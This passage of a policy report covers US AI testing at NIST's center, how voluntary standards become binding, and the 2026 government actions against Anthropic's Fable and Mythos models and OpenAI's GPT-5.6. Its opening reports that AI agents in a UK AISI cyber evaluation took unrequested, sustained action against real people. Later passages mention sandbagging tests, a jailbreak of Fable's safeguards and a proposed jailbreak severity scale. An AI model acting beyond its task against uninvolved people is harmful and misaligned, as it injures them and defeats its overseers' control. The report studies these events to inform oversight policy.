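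Deeper testing also creates problems that a small center would struggle to handle. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation, testers gave AI agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after reporting the incident in August. Several of its teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before most testing resumed around the end of September. A center with less than a third of the staff would have fewer people to spare for such work.

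### Models that never leave the company

Pre-deployment evaluations assume that a model will be released. So does the voluntary review under EO 14409, in which developers are asked to provide certain models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. If a developer uses a model only inside the company, there is no release date to set the timing of the review.

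An unreleased model can still do harm. Engineers may let it write code, run experiments and use internal systems, and it could leave a flaw in the company's software or access outside computers without permission. UK AISI's incident showed that agents can act against people uninvolved in a test, whether or not the model is ever released. A developer might also use its best model to build a better one, and the government would see the results only when a later model came up for release.

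Outside evaluators seem to test AI self-improvement the least. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has sections on outside evaluations of cyber capabilities and of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Under AI self-improvement, it lists four tests and no outside evaluator.

When NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by the center, it said they included leading models that "remain unreleased." It did not explain whether the developers were about to release these models, had decided against it or were using them in-house. The center's remit covers "commercial" systems, which may not include models used in-house.

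A voluntary agreement could close this gap, though more money would not. A developer could promise the center access when its staff begin to rely on a model, instead of when customers do. The two sides would have to define that point carefully, because developers train many experimental versions and the center could not examine them all. They might choose a level of capability, or the point at which a model gets permission to change the company's own code. The developer would still have to agree to the clause and tell the center when a model reached that point.

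## How voluntary standards become binding

NIST's publications do not bind companies by themselves, but many have become compulsory because a legislature, regulator or purchasing office referred to them in its own law, rule or contract. Companies must then follow the document to get something they want, such as a sale, a license or a defense in court. States made the fuel pump handbook compulsory this way, and other bodies could do the same with the center's test methods without any change to NIST's mandate.

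### Borrowing a text

*Incorporation by reference* means making an outside document part of a rule by naming it instead of reprinting it. Federal agencies must publish their rules, and under a statute quoted in the Code of Federal Regulations (*1 CFR § 51.1*, 2022), the outside document is "deemed published" if the people affected can obtain it and the director of the Federal Register approves the reference. The Office of the Federal Register (2023) recommends incorporation by reference as an efficient way for agencies to rely on voluntary consensus standards.

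The approval covers a single edition of a standard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), later revisions do not become part of the rule, so companies stay bound by the old text until the agency amends it. This would be awkward for AI testing because a regulator could be left requiring an outdated test, such as one based on GPQA Diamond, which is now too easy to separate the leading models.

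A *safe harbor* is a legal protection for people who follow a stated practice. Ohio created one for cybersecurity in 2018. A company sued there over a data breach has a defense if its security program reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law doesn't require companies to follow any of these frameworks, but those that don't can't use the defense.

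### Encryption products and the queue for approval

Federal agencies are the easiest organizations to bind, because the government can give them orders. Under federal computer security law, the Secretary of Commerce can make NIST's standards compulsory for agencies' systems, except national security systems. A 2017 order also required agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework, but it is hard to check whether anyone has followed a framework.

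Compliance with Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 is much easier to check. The standard sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. An agency that encrypts sensitive information must use a validated module, and NIST regards data encrypted by any other module as unprotected.

A company that wants to sell to agencies hires a private laboratory that NIST has accredited. The laboratory tests the module and sends a report to reviewers from NIST and its Canadian partner agency, who decide whether to issue a certificate. In an early survey, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in almost half of the modules they tested.

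The main drawback is that modules have waited more than a year for government review. The certificate covers a particular version, so a company that repairs a flaw may have to seek approval again. Until the repaired version is approved, customers have to choose between it and an approved version with a known flaw. Moving to a new edition of the standard is also slow. NIST approved the current edition, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019 and planned to let certificates under the previous edition run until September 2026.

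A long review is tolerable for an encryption module, which may stay in use for years. If certifying a frontier model took a year, its developer would probably have replaced it by the time the review ended.

### SP 800-171 and the audits that never started

Military contractors hold a lot of information that is not secret but could help an adversary, such as technical drawings. In June 2015 NIST published Special Publication (SP) 800-171, a list of security requirements for companies that keep such information on their own computers. Many of the requirements are concrete, such as the rule that certain users must log in with more than a password.

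In August 2015, two months after SP 800-171 was published, the Pentagon made it binding by putting it into a standard contract clause. It later gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply, but checking that they had done so took far longer than imposing the requirement.

| Date | Step | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 | |
| August 2015 | The Pentagon puts it into a contract clause | 2 months |
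| December 2017 | Deadline for contractors to comply | 2 years 6 months |
| July 2019 | The inspector general reports weak compliance | 4 years 1 month |
| September 2020 | The Pentagon issues a rule on assessing contractors | 5 years 3 months |
| November 2025 | Certification program begins, with self-assessments | 10 years 5 months |
| July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends the next phase | 11 years 1 month |
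| November 2026 | Planned start of outside audits | 11 years 5 months |

At first, the Pentagon relied on *self-attestation*, in which a company declares that it complies. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) tested those declarations. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, mostly because those companies did not keep the relevant information on their own networks, and found deficiencies at all nine that remained. These included weak passwords and known vulnerabilities left unfixed.

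Nine companies are too few to show how common the problem was, and the auditors did not choose them as a statistical sample. Their other main finding, which does not depend on the sample, was that the Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before or after awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved protected information.

The audit also showed that a binding minimum can become a maximum. The auditors wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters. The Pentagon's information office refused, arguing that a federal regulation prohibited requiring this. That regulation makes SP 800-171 the standard for this kind of information on contractors' systems. The inspector general disagreed. A federal oversight website still lists as open a recommendation to the information office from the audit (DoD Office of Inspector General,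 2019).

In 2019 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it as an attempt to move contractors away from self-attestation. For many contracts, an outside assessor would have to confirm that the company met NIST's requirements. The Pentagon issued a first version in 2020 and then redesigned the program. It proposed new program rules in December 2023 and completed the contract rule in September 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).

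Even then, the first phase required only self-assessments. SecurityWeek reported that outside assessments for new contracts were to start on November 10, 2026. The Pentagon suspended the second phase on July 13 of that year.

### Why the Pentagon backed off

Stone (2026), in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, reported that small suppliers faced costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an audit, and that some were considering leaving military work. According to Fenwick's *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*, the program covered an estimated 338,000 companies and other entities, including 230,000 small businesses, though many of them would not have needed an outside audit.

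The audits were only part of the expense. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, dropping the audit saves about a third of the cost. Firms must still pay the rest to meet the NIST requirements, which have not changed. Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* quotes Michael Duffey, the official in charge of acquisition, as saying, "We're not relaxing the standards by any means."

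The savings mean knowing less about whether companies comply. Travis argues in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC* that self-attestation has already failed and that nothing can replace third-party verification. Travis runs the body that accredits the assessors, and that body has an interest in the audits, but the inspector general, who had no such interest, found much the same thing in 2019. Contractors mostly disagreed with Travis. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), more than half of over 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review supported the pause.

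Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reported that on September 3 the Pentagon ordered its contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts. The underlying program rules have not been repealed, according to the law firm McDermott. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in late October the task force reviewing the program set out short- and medium-term changes.

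In the meantime, the threat of a lawsuit gives contractors some of the incentive to comply that audits would. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that the suspension does not reduce this risk for contractors that file inaccurate self-assessments.

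In June 2026 the contractor Logzone paid about $500,000 to settle allegations that it had given itself a nearly perfect score, which a Pentagon audit had found to be wildly inaccurate. That is not much more than the $388,600 a small firm might spend to comply and assess itself honestly. A settlement of that size strongly deters only companies that expect to be caught, and the government caught Logzone because it audited the company.

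NIST also revised SP 800-171 while the Pentagon was working out how to check compliance with it. The original contract clause required contractors to follow the version in force when the government invited bids. Shortly before NIST issued the third revision in 2024, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to keep using the second, because contractors and assessors had prepared for it. The Pentagon still enforces the second revision.

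### The energy regulator that said no

Congress tried to arrange in advance for a regulator to adopt standards for the "smart grid," an electricity network whose meters, substations and control centers exchange data. A 2007 law gave NIST the job of coordinating standards so that equipment from different makers could work together. Once NIST's work had led to "sufficient consensus," the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales and transmission, was supposed to adopt the necessary standards. Morgan Lewis (2010), a law firm, noted that the law gave FERC no power to enforce the standards, so FERC would have to rely on its older powers over electric utilities.

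By January 2010, NIST had published a framework listing 75 families of existing standards, and that October it told FERC that five families were ready for regulators to consider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Opens Docket for Smart Grid Rulemaking Proceeding* (2010), hundreds of standards might follow. But FERC (2010), in its notice opening the matter, did not decide whether consensus existed.

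On July 19, 2011, FERC declined to start writing a rule to adopt the smart grid standards because it found too little consensus. Speakers at two public meetings had doubted that there was enough agreement, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC finds insufficient consensus to issue rulemaking on smart grid* (2011). Morgan Lewis (2011) quotes FERC as pointing to "nearly unanimous" industry comments. Companies were worried about cybersecurity and about what might go wrong if FERC adopted the standards too soon.

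More than 680 organizations joined the panel NIST set up to develop the standards, but this was weak evidence that they supported making the standards mandatory. Joining a voluntary process commits a company to very little, and a company can find a standard useful without agreeing that the government should require it.

NIST did not want a rule either. GoGeomatics' *FERC decides not to mandate NIST smart grid standards* reported that in April 2011 NIST had urged FERC to endorse its framework as guidance "rather than mandating" individual standards. In *Empowering Consumers and Promoting Innovation through the Smart Grid*, Arnold, who coordinated the smart-grid work, defended FERC's decision to Congress on NIST's behalf, saying that few if any standards of this kind for national infrastructure had ever become regulation and that voluntary use might be enough in many cases.

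Arnold's argument was reasonable for the smart grid, because a utility that buys incompatible meters pays for its own mistake. It is less persuasive for a model that helps someone attack a hospital, because much of the harm would fall on people who never dealt with the developer.

### Voting machines

For voting machines, Congress gave the technical work to NIST and the final decisions to the Election Assistance Commission, which it created after the disputed presidential election of 2000. NIST's director chairs the committee that helps draft guidelines for voting systems, and NIST evaluates testing laboratories and recommends them to the commission. The commission adopts the guidelines, accredits the laboratories and certifies the machines.

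NIST therefore never has to tell a manufacturer that its machine has failed, and can keep working with that manufacturer on the next set of guidelines. States decide whether to require the commission's certification, so even this arrangement is partly voluntary.

The arrangement depends on the commission having enough members to vote. By the end of 2010 it had too few, and it could not adopt revised guidelines until new commissioners took office in 2015. It adopted the next full edition in February 2021 and certified the first machine under it in 2025. Manufacturers had little reason to seek certification under the new edition quickly, because they could keep selling machines certified under older ones.

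### States and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes how an organization can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems, and it contains no pass-or-fail tests for models. Several states have nevertheless written it into law.

A Texas law in force since January 1, 2026, bans, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves. The state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot put right. A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's companion document on generative AI or another recognized framework.

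But "substantially complies" is hard to apply to a document that lets each organization decide what to do. In court, each side could hire an expert to argue over whether a company had substantially complied, and a company with more complete paperwork would probably have an advantage.

The Texas law also refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document. This avoids the outdated editions that federal incorporation can leave in force, but NIST can then change the defense available in Texas by revising the document. The AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI framework. If NIST makes similar changes to the companion document, the text Texas companies have to follow for the defense will change without a vote in the Texas legislature.

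Montana's milder law, passed in 2025, requires a company that uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk policy that takes NIST's framework or an international equivalent into account. Colorado's legislature passed a more ambitious law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, with a defense for companies that followed the framework and corrected their own violations. It then postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, while lawmakers argued about rewriting it, so no company could use the defense for two years after the vote.

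California's approach is the most relevant to frontier models, although its law does not name NIST's framework. Since January 1, 2026, the largest frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards. They must also follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. California could therefore enforce a developer's published promise to follow the center's guidance on benchmarks, which might lead cautious developers to promise less.

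### What frontier testing has and lacks

FIPS 140 has gone further than the other standards because laboratories can test products against it, federal agencies have to buy products that pass, and government reviewers check the results. Its requirements stay useful long enough to justify the wait for validation. Frontier model evaluation has only some of these advantages, and only in part.

A purchasing office could use the center's draft guidance on benchmarks to check whether a developer's test report gives the number of attempts, the margin of error and the safeguards in use. The guidance sets no pass mark, so the office could not use it to decide whether the model was safe enough to buy. The first binding rule to use the center's work will therefore probably be about how developers report their tests.

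Federal departments are the most likely to adopt such a rule, because they can put it into contracts without waiting for Congress. The Pentagon did this with SP 800-171 in two months. The rule would bind only developers that wanted the contract, and only for as long as the department thought the requirement was worth its cost.

A regulator that needed consensus might have more trouble. Almost the whole electricity industry opposed the smart-grid rule, and there are so few frontier developers that two or three objections could have a similar effect. The developers seem less hostile than the utilities were, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for compulsory evaluations, but neither company has agreed to a specific limit on a model's capabilities.

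Checking compliance would be easier than it was for the Pentagon in one respect, because the Pentagon had hundreds of thousands of contractors and the center has testing agreements with five developers. If the developers agreed, a well-funded center could examine each company's main models itself. NIST could also accredit private laboratories, as it does for encryption, once there was a settled method to accredit them against.

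Without outside checks, a government customer would have to rely on the developer's own test reports, much as the Pentagon relies on contractors' scores. A developer that knowingly falsified a report to win a federal contract could be sued under the False Claims Act. But someone would first have to discover the falsehood, which would be hard for outsiders who could not run the same version of the model.

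The speed of AI development is a harder problem. Requiring more than a password was good advice in 2015 and still is, so SP 800-171 remained useful through more than a decade of delays, but a set of hacking tasks can become too easy within months. A lawmaker could get around this by requiring the testing procedure and letting the center choose and update the tasks. That would keep the tests current, but, as in Texas, anyone who could direct NIST's work could change what the law required.

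## Who decides what happens after a test

Writing a test into a binding rule takes months at best, and in June 2026 the Trump administration acted without waiting for one. Within two weeks, it forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. The center helped test all three models, but other officials made the decisions. No law required those officials to read the center's results or act on them.

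### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The government's formal process for examining new models dates from June 2, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The benchmark was to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

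The three agencies had to consult NIST, among other offices, about this work, but NIST is not among the offices the NSA director must consult before designating a particular model. So NIST can advise on how to build the test, but it has no guaranteed say in what a result means for any one model. The order does not mention the center, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) pointed out, though it lets the three agencies work with others "as appropriate."

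The order also sets no consequence for a bad result. The developer of a covered model is invited to share it and can decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks.

NIST usually publishes its drafts and asks for comments. In this case the criteria are secret, so developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted. Secrecy protects the test questions, but hiding what happens to a model that crosses the threshold is harder to justify.

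Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The disclaimer means only that section 3 creates no such power, so a White House official overstated it when he or she later described it as a ban on licensing. Section 5 leaves intact the powers that agencies already had, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### From 90 days to 30

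An earlier draft would have given testers more time and NIST a smaller role. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the May draft asked developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. Treasury would have run the reviews with the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director; the Commerce Department was not listed. Companies that already tested with the center would have faced a separate, classified process, according to PPC Land.

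President Trump withdrew the draft on May 21, reportedly because he worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the period in the draft as "up to 90 days," so accounts differ on whether 90 days was a minimum or a maximum. The final order cut the period to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's description of the shorter period as the industry's "latest victory."

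NIST gained the right to be consulted, but the government's testers lost about two months with each model. The lost time probably matters more, because thorough testing takes time.

The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. On August 3 an official confirmed to CBS News that it was complete, gave no details and said that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks on next steps were under way. Several senators wrote to ask what the framework contained, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By early December there was no sign that the administration had released the text.

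This leaves the center's place in the process unclear. Transformer reported in July that the center was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The center may well be running some of the tests, but outsiders cannot check this and do not know who receives the results.

### How the government shut down Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

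On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called too. The next day officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

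David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials described what followed as a last resort. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 that afternoon, and users had lost access to Fable by about ten o'clock.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export license for something that did not previously require one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off the models for everyone.

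The letter relied on a 2018 law that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Both were weak grounds, because Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Commerce had also said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

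Commerce often sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, but he did not decide alone. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that drew on Politico's reporting, the calls with Amodei included Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Transformer also names several White House aides and attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence around the president. Transformer's list of officials who weighed in at first does not include Chris Fall, who then led the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic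 the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

### A measurement question nobody waited for

Whether Amazon's finding justified a shutdown depended largely on whether other models could do the same things without a jailbreak. If they could, shutting Fable down would barely slow an attacker.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all of the models Anthropic tried, at least eight, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

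The center makes such comparisons routinely and could probably have produced a first answer within days. That answer might not have settled the matter, because officials may have had other reasons to act. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported one such reason, a concern about Chinese access that no test of Fable's safeguards could have resolved.

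Accounts of the center's influence conflict. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave Congress a different impression in July. He testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled this and named the center.

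Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and the center, which the administration had told to stop publishing its assessments, has not confirmed it. But the timing supports Transformer, because only about a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, which left little time to test the new claim. Kessler also said that other agencies had done no formal review.

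The center may have had more influence on ending the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The center reviewed the safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed the change. A favorable test would have given officials a respectable reason to back down. But Transformer credits Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with pressing Commerce to reopen access.

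### GPT-5.6: a request, then a green light

The government used no legal power against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI opened the model to only about 20 companies.

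Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government names and the government sent back its views. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default." It was free to refuse, but Anthropic had refused a request two weeks earlier and lost both of its newest models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

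The center was more closely involved in the decision this time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the center ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI announced a general release for July 9, as *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) also reported. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light," saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

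| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction began | June 12, three days after release | June 26, at launch |
| Legal power | Export control letter | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody at first; from June 26, selected US organizations could use Mythos 5 | About 20 companies that the government had approved |
| The center's reported part | Tested the model before the shutdown and its safeguards before the return | Tested the model during the limited release |
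| Wider release | July 1, for Fable 5 | July 9 |

The GPT-5.6 tests are the best evidence from 2026 that the center's work can affect a release, because they came immediately before the reported approval, but this evidence is weak. Transformer judged the center peripheral to this decision too. Neither the results nor the criteria are public, so nobody outside the process can say whether a worse score would have prevented the model's release.

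Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants it to disclose its reasons and let the courts review them. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts." Either proposal would give the center's test results more weight, because officials would have to defend a decision that ignored them.

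### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now counts as SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

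The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
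| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes one purpose of the controls, which is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways."

The companies appear to be responsible for writing the standards. The commitments call the standards "internal" and do not require the six companies to use the same text, publish it or base it on anything from NIST. An auditor hired by each company and a committee of that company's board will do the checking. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, can ask how the work is going. None of the other officials whom Stan places at the December meeting works for NIST.

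Awkwardly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If every company writes its own standards, a company with lax ones will pass easily, and readers will learn little from comparing the six audits.

NIST could fix much of this under its existing mandate. It could publish a common list of controls, like SP 800-171, and accredit the auditors, as it does encryption laboratories. An open drafting process could not finish by January 31, so the companies could start with their own texts and agree now to replace them with a common one later.

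The accord and the center's testing agreements also cover different groups of companies. Microsoft has an agreement with the center but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but the center has not announced an agreement with either. The auditors those two companies hire may be the main outside check on their models before release.

### Should the tester also decide?

One response to the events of 2026 is that a test has no force unless a decision is tied to its result. A developer can release a model despite a bad result, and officials can stop a model without consulting the people who tested it. On this view, the center needs the power to block a release, which some bills in Congress would give the government, or at least a guarantee that somebody will act on its findings. Courts could also impose consequences. Commenting on OpenAI's policy proposals, the Institute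 for Security and Technology (2026) argued that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other obligations their force, but that OpenAI had left the details to policymakers.

The opposing view is that keeping the tester separate from the decider protects the test. Developers might share less with a center that could block a release, and its scores could become evidence in lawsuits. Its testers might also skew their results for fear of blocking a valuable product or missing a danger. NIST's work on voting machines, which another body certifies, gives this view some support.

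Companies' behavior after June does not suggest that a threat from other officials drives them away from the testers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, its own technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. But it made these promises in the announcement that reported the end of the export controls, so they may have been among the conditions for lifting them. Providing access for several years is also harder than promising it.

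Testing and enforcement were also less separate than they looked. Lutnick oversees both NIST and the bureau that enforces export controls, and Kessler named the center when Congress asked who had assessed the risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that what it showed the testers might soon support an order against it. In June 2026, the arrangement therefore had the main disadvantage of each approach, because companies had reason to fear the center's tests even though those tests apparently did little to guide the decision.

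Better records could show which view is closer to the truth. The case for giving the tester power would be stronger if developers had released models without fixing serious flaws the center had warned them about, especially where a fix would have been expensive. The repairs OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 don't settle the question because they were easy to make. The case for separation would be stronger if, after seeing what happened to Fable, developers had given the center less time with their models or had stopped removing safeguards for it. It would also be stronger if testers elsewhere had changed how they scored models once a release depended on the score.

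The center has most of the American evidence, and it could publish yearly totals without revealing any company's secrets.

Congress could also connect the two jobs without merging them. A law could require officials to get the center's findings before they restrict a model, or within a few days in an emergency, and to explain in writing any decision that contradicts them. The center would still have no power over companies. Such a rule would have required someone to ask on June 12 whether Fable gave attackers anything they could not get from other models.

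Officials would also need an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. NIST could develop such a scale in public and test whether different laboratories give the same jailbreak the same score. An official with legal authority would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model off the market.

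## Independence from political direction

Officials who can ignore a test result can also interfere with the testing body by dismissing its head, cutting its budget, choosing what it tests or keeping its findings from the public. A testing body may be protected from some of these pressures but not others. The law gives NIST little protection from any of the four, and the center even less.

| What officials might control | What the law provides | What it leaves open |
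|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent | The president can remove the director at any time, and no statute covers the center's head |
| The money | Congress sets the appropriation | Congress can change it every year |
| Which tests to run | NIST may develop test methods and study AI risks | The Secretary of Commerce sets the center's tasks |
| What to publish | NIST may publish technical data | No statute requires the center to publish its findings |

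The law also gives NIST a visiting committee of outside experts, but the committee can only advise. Otherwise the agency's independence depends on its reputation. A Secretary who overrules its scientists may lose the trust of people whose help the government needs, as Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks did in 1953.

### A powder for dead batteries

In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie of Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2, a powder he said would revive worn-out batteries. Chemists at the National Bureau of Standards found that it was mostly sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate, two common salts. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's own history, the Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped.

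Ritchie nevertheless had many satisfied customers. A battery that has stood unused for a long time can often recover if it is charged slowly. Ritchie's instructions called for slow charging, so customers saw their batteries recover and credited the powder. To find out whether the powder did anything, someone had to give similar batteries the same treatment without it.

The Bureau rarely tested commercial products unless another agency asked. In this case the requests came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was concerned with false advertising, and the Post Office, which was concerned with mail fraud. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) put all testing for such agencies at less than 0.05 percent of the Bureau's work. Ritchie's distributors complained to Congress that the Bureau was unfair, and in the second half of 1951 the Bureau received letters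 from 28 senators.

Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, tried to settle the matter with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. In June 1952 the staff treated a randomly chosen half of a set of numbered batteries with the powder, and only Astin knew which ones. The powder made no difference. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from ten of the batteries and could not tell which had been treated. Ritchie rejected the result, saying the Bureau had not followed his instructions on when to replace acid with water.

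That December, the staff of a Senate committee announced that tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supported Ritchie, although MIT's researchers had reached no conclusion about the powder's commercial value. The Bureau repeated their work and could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated batteries gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only in acid much weaker than a working battery normally contains.

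### How Astin lost his job and got it back

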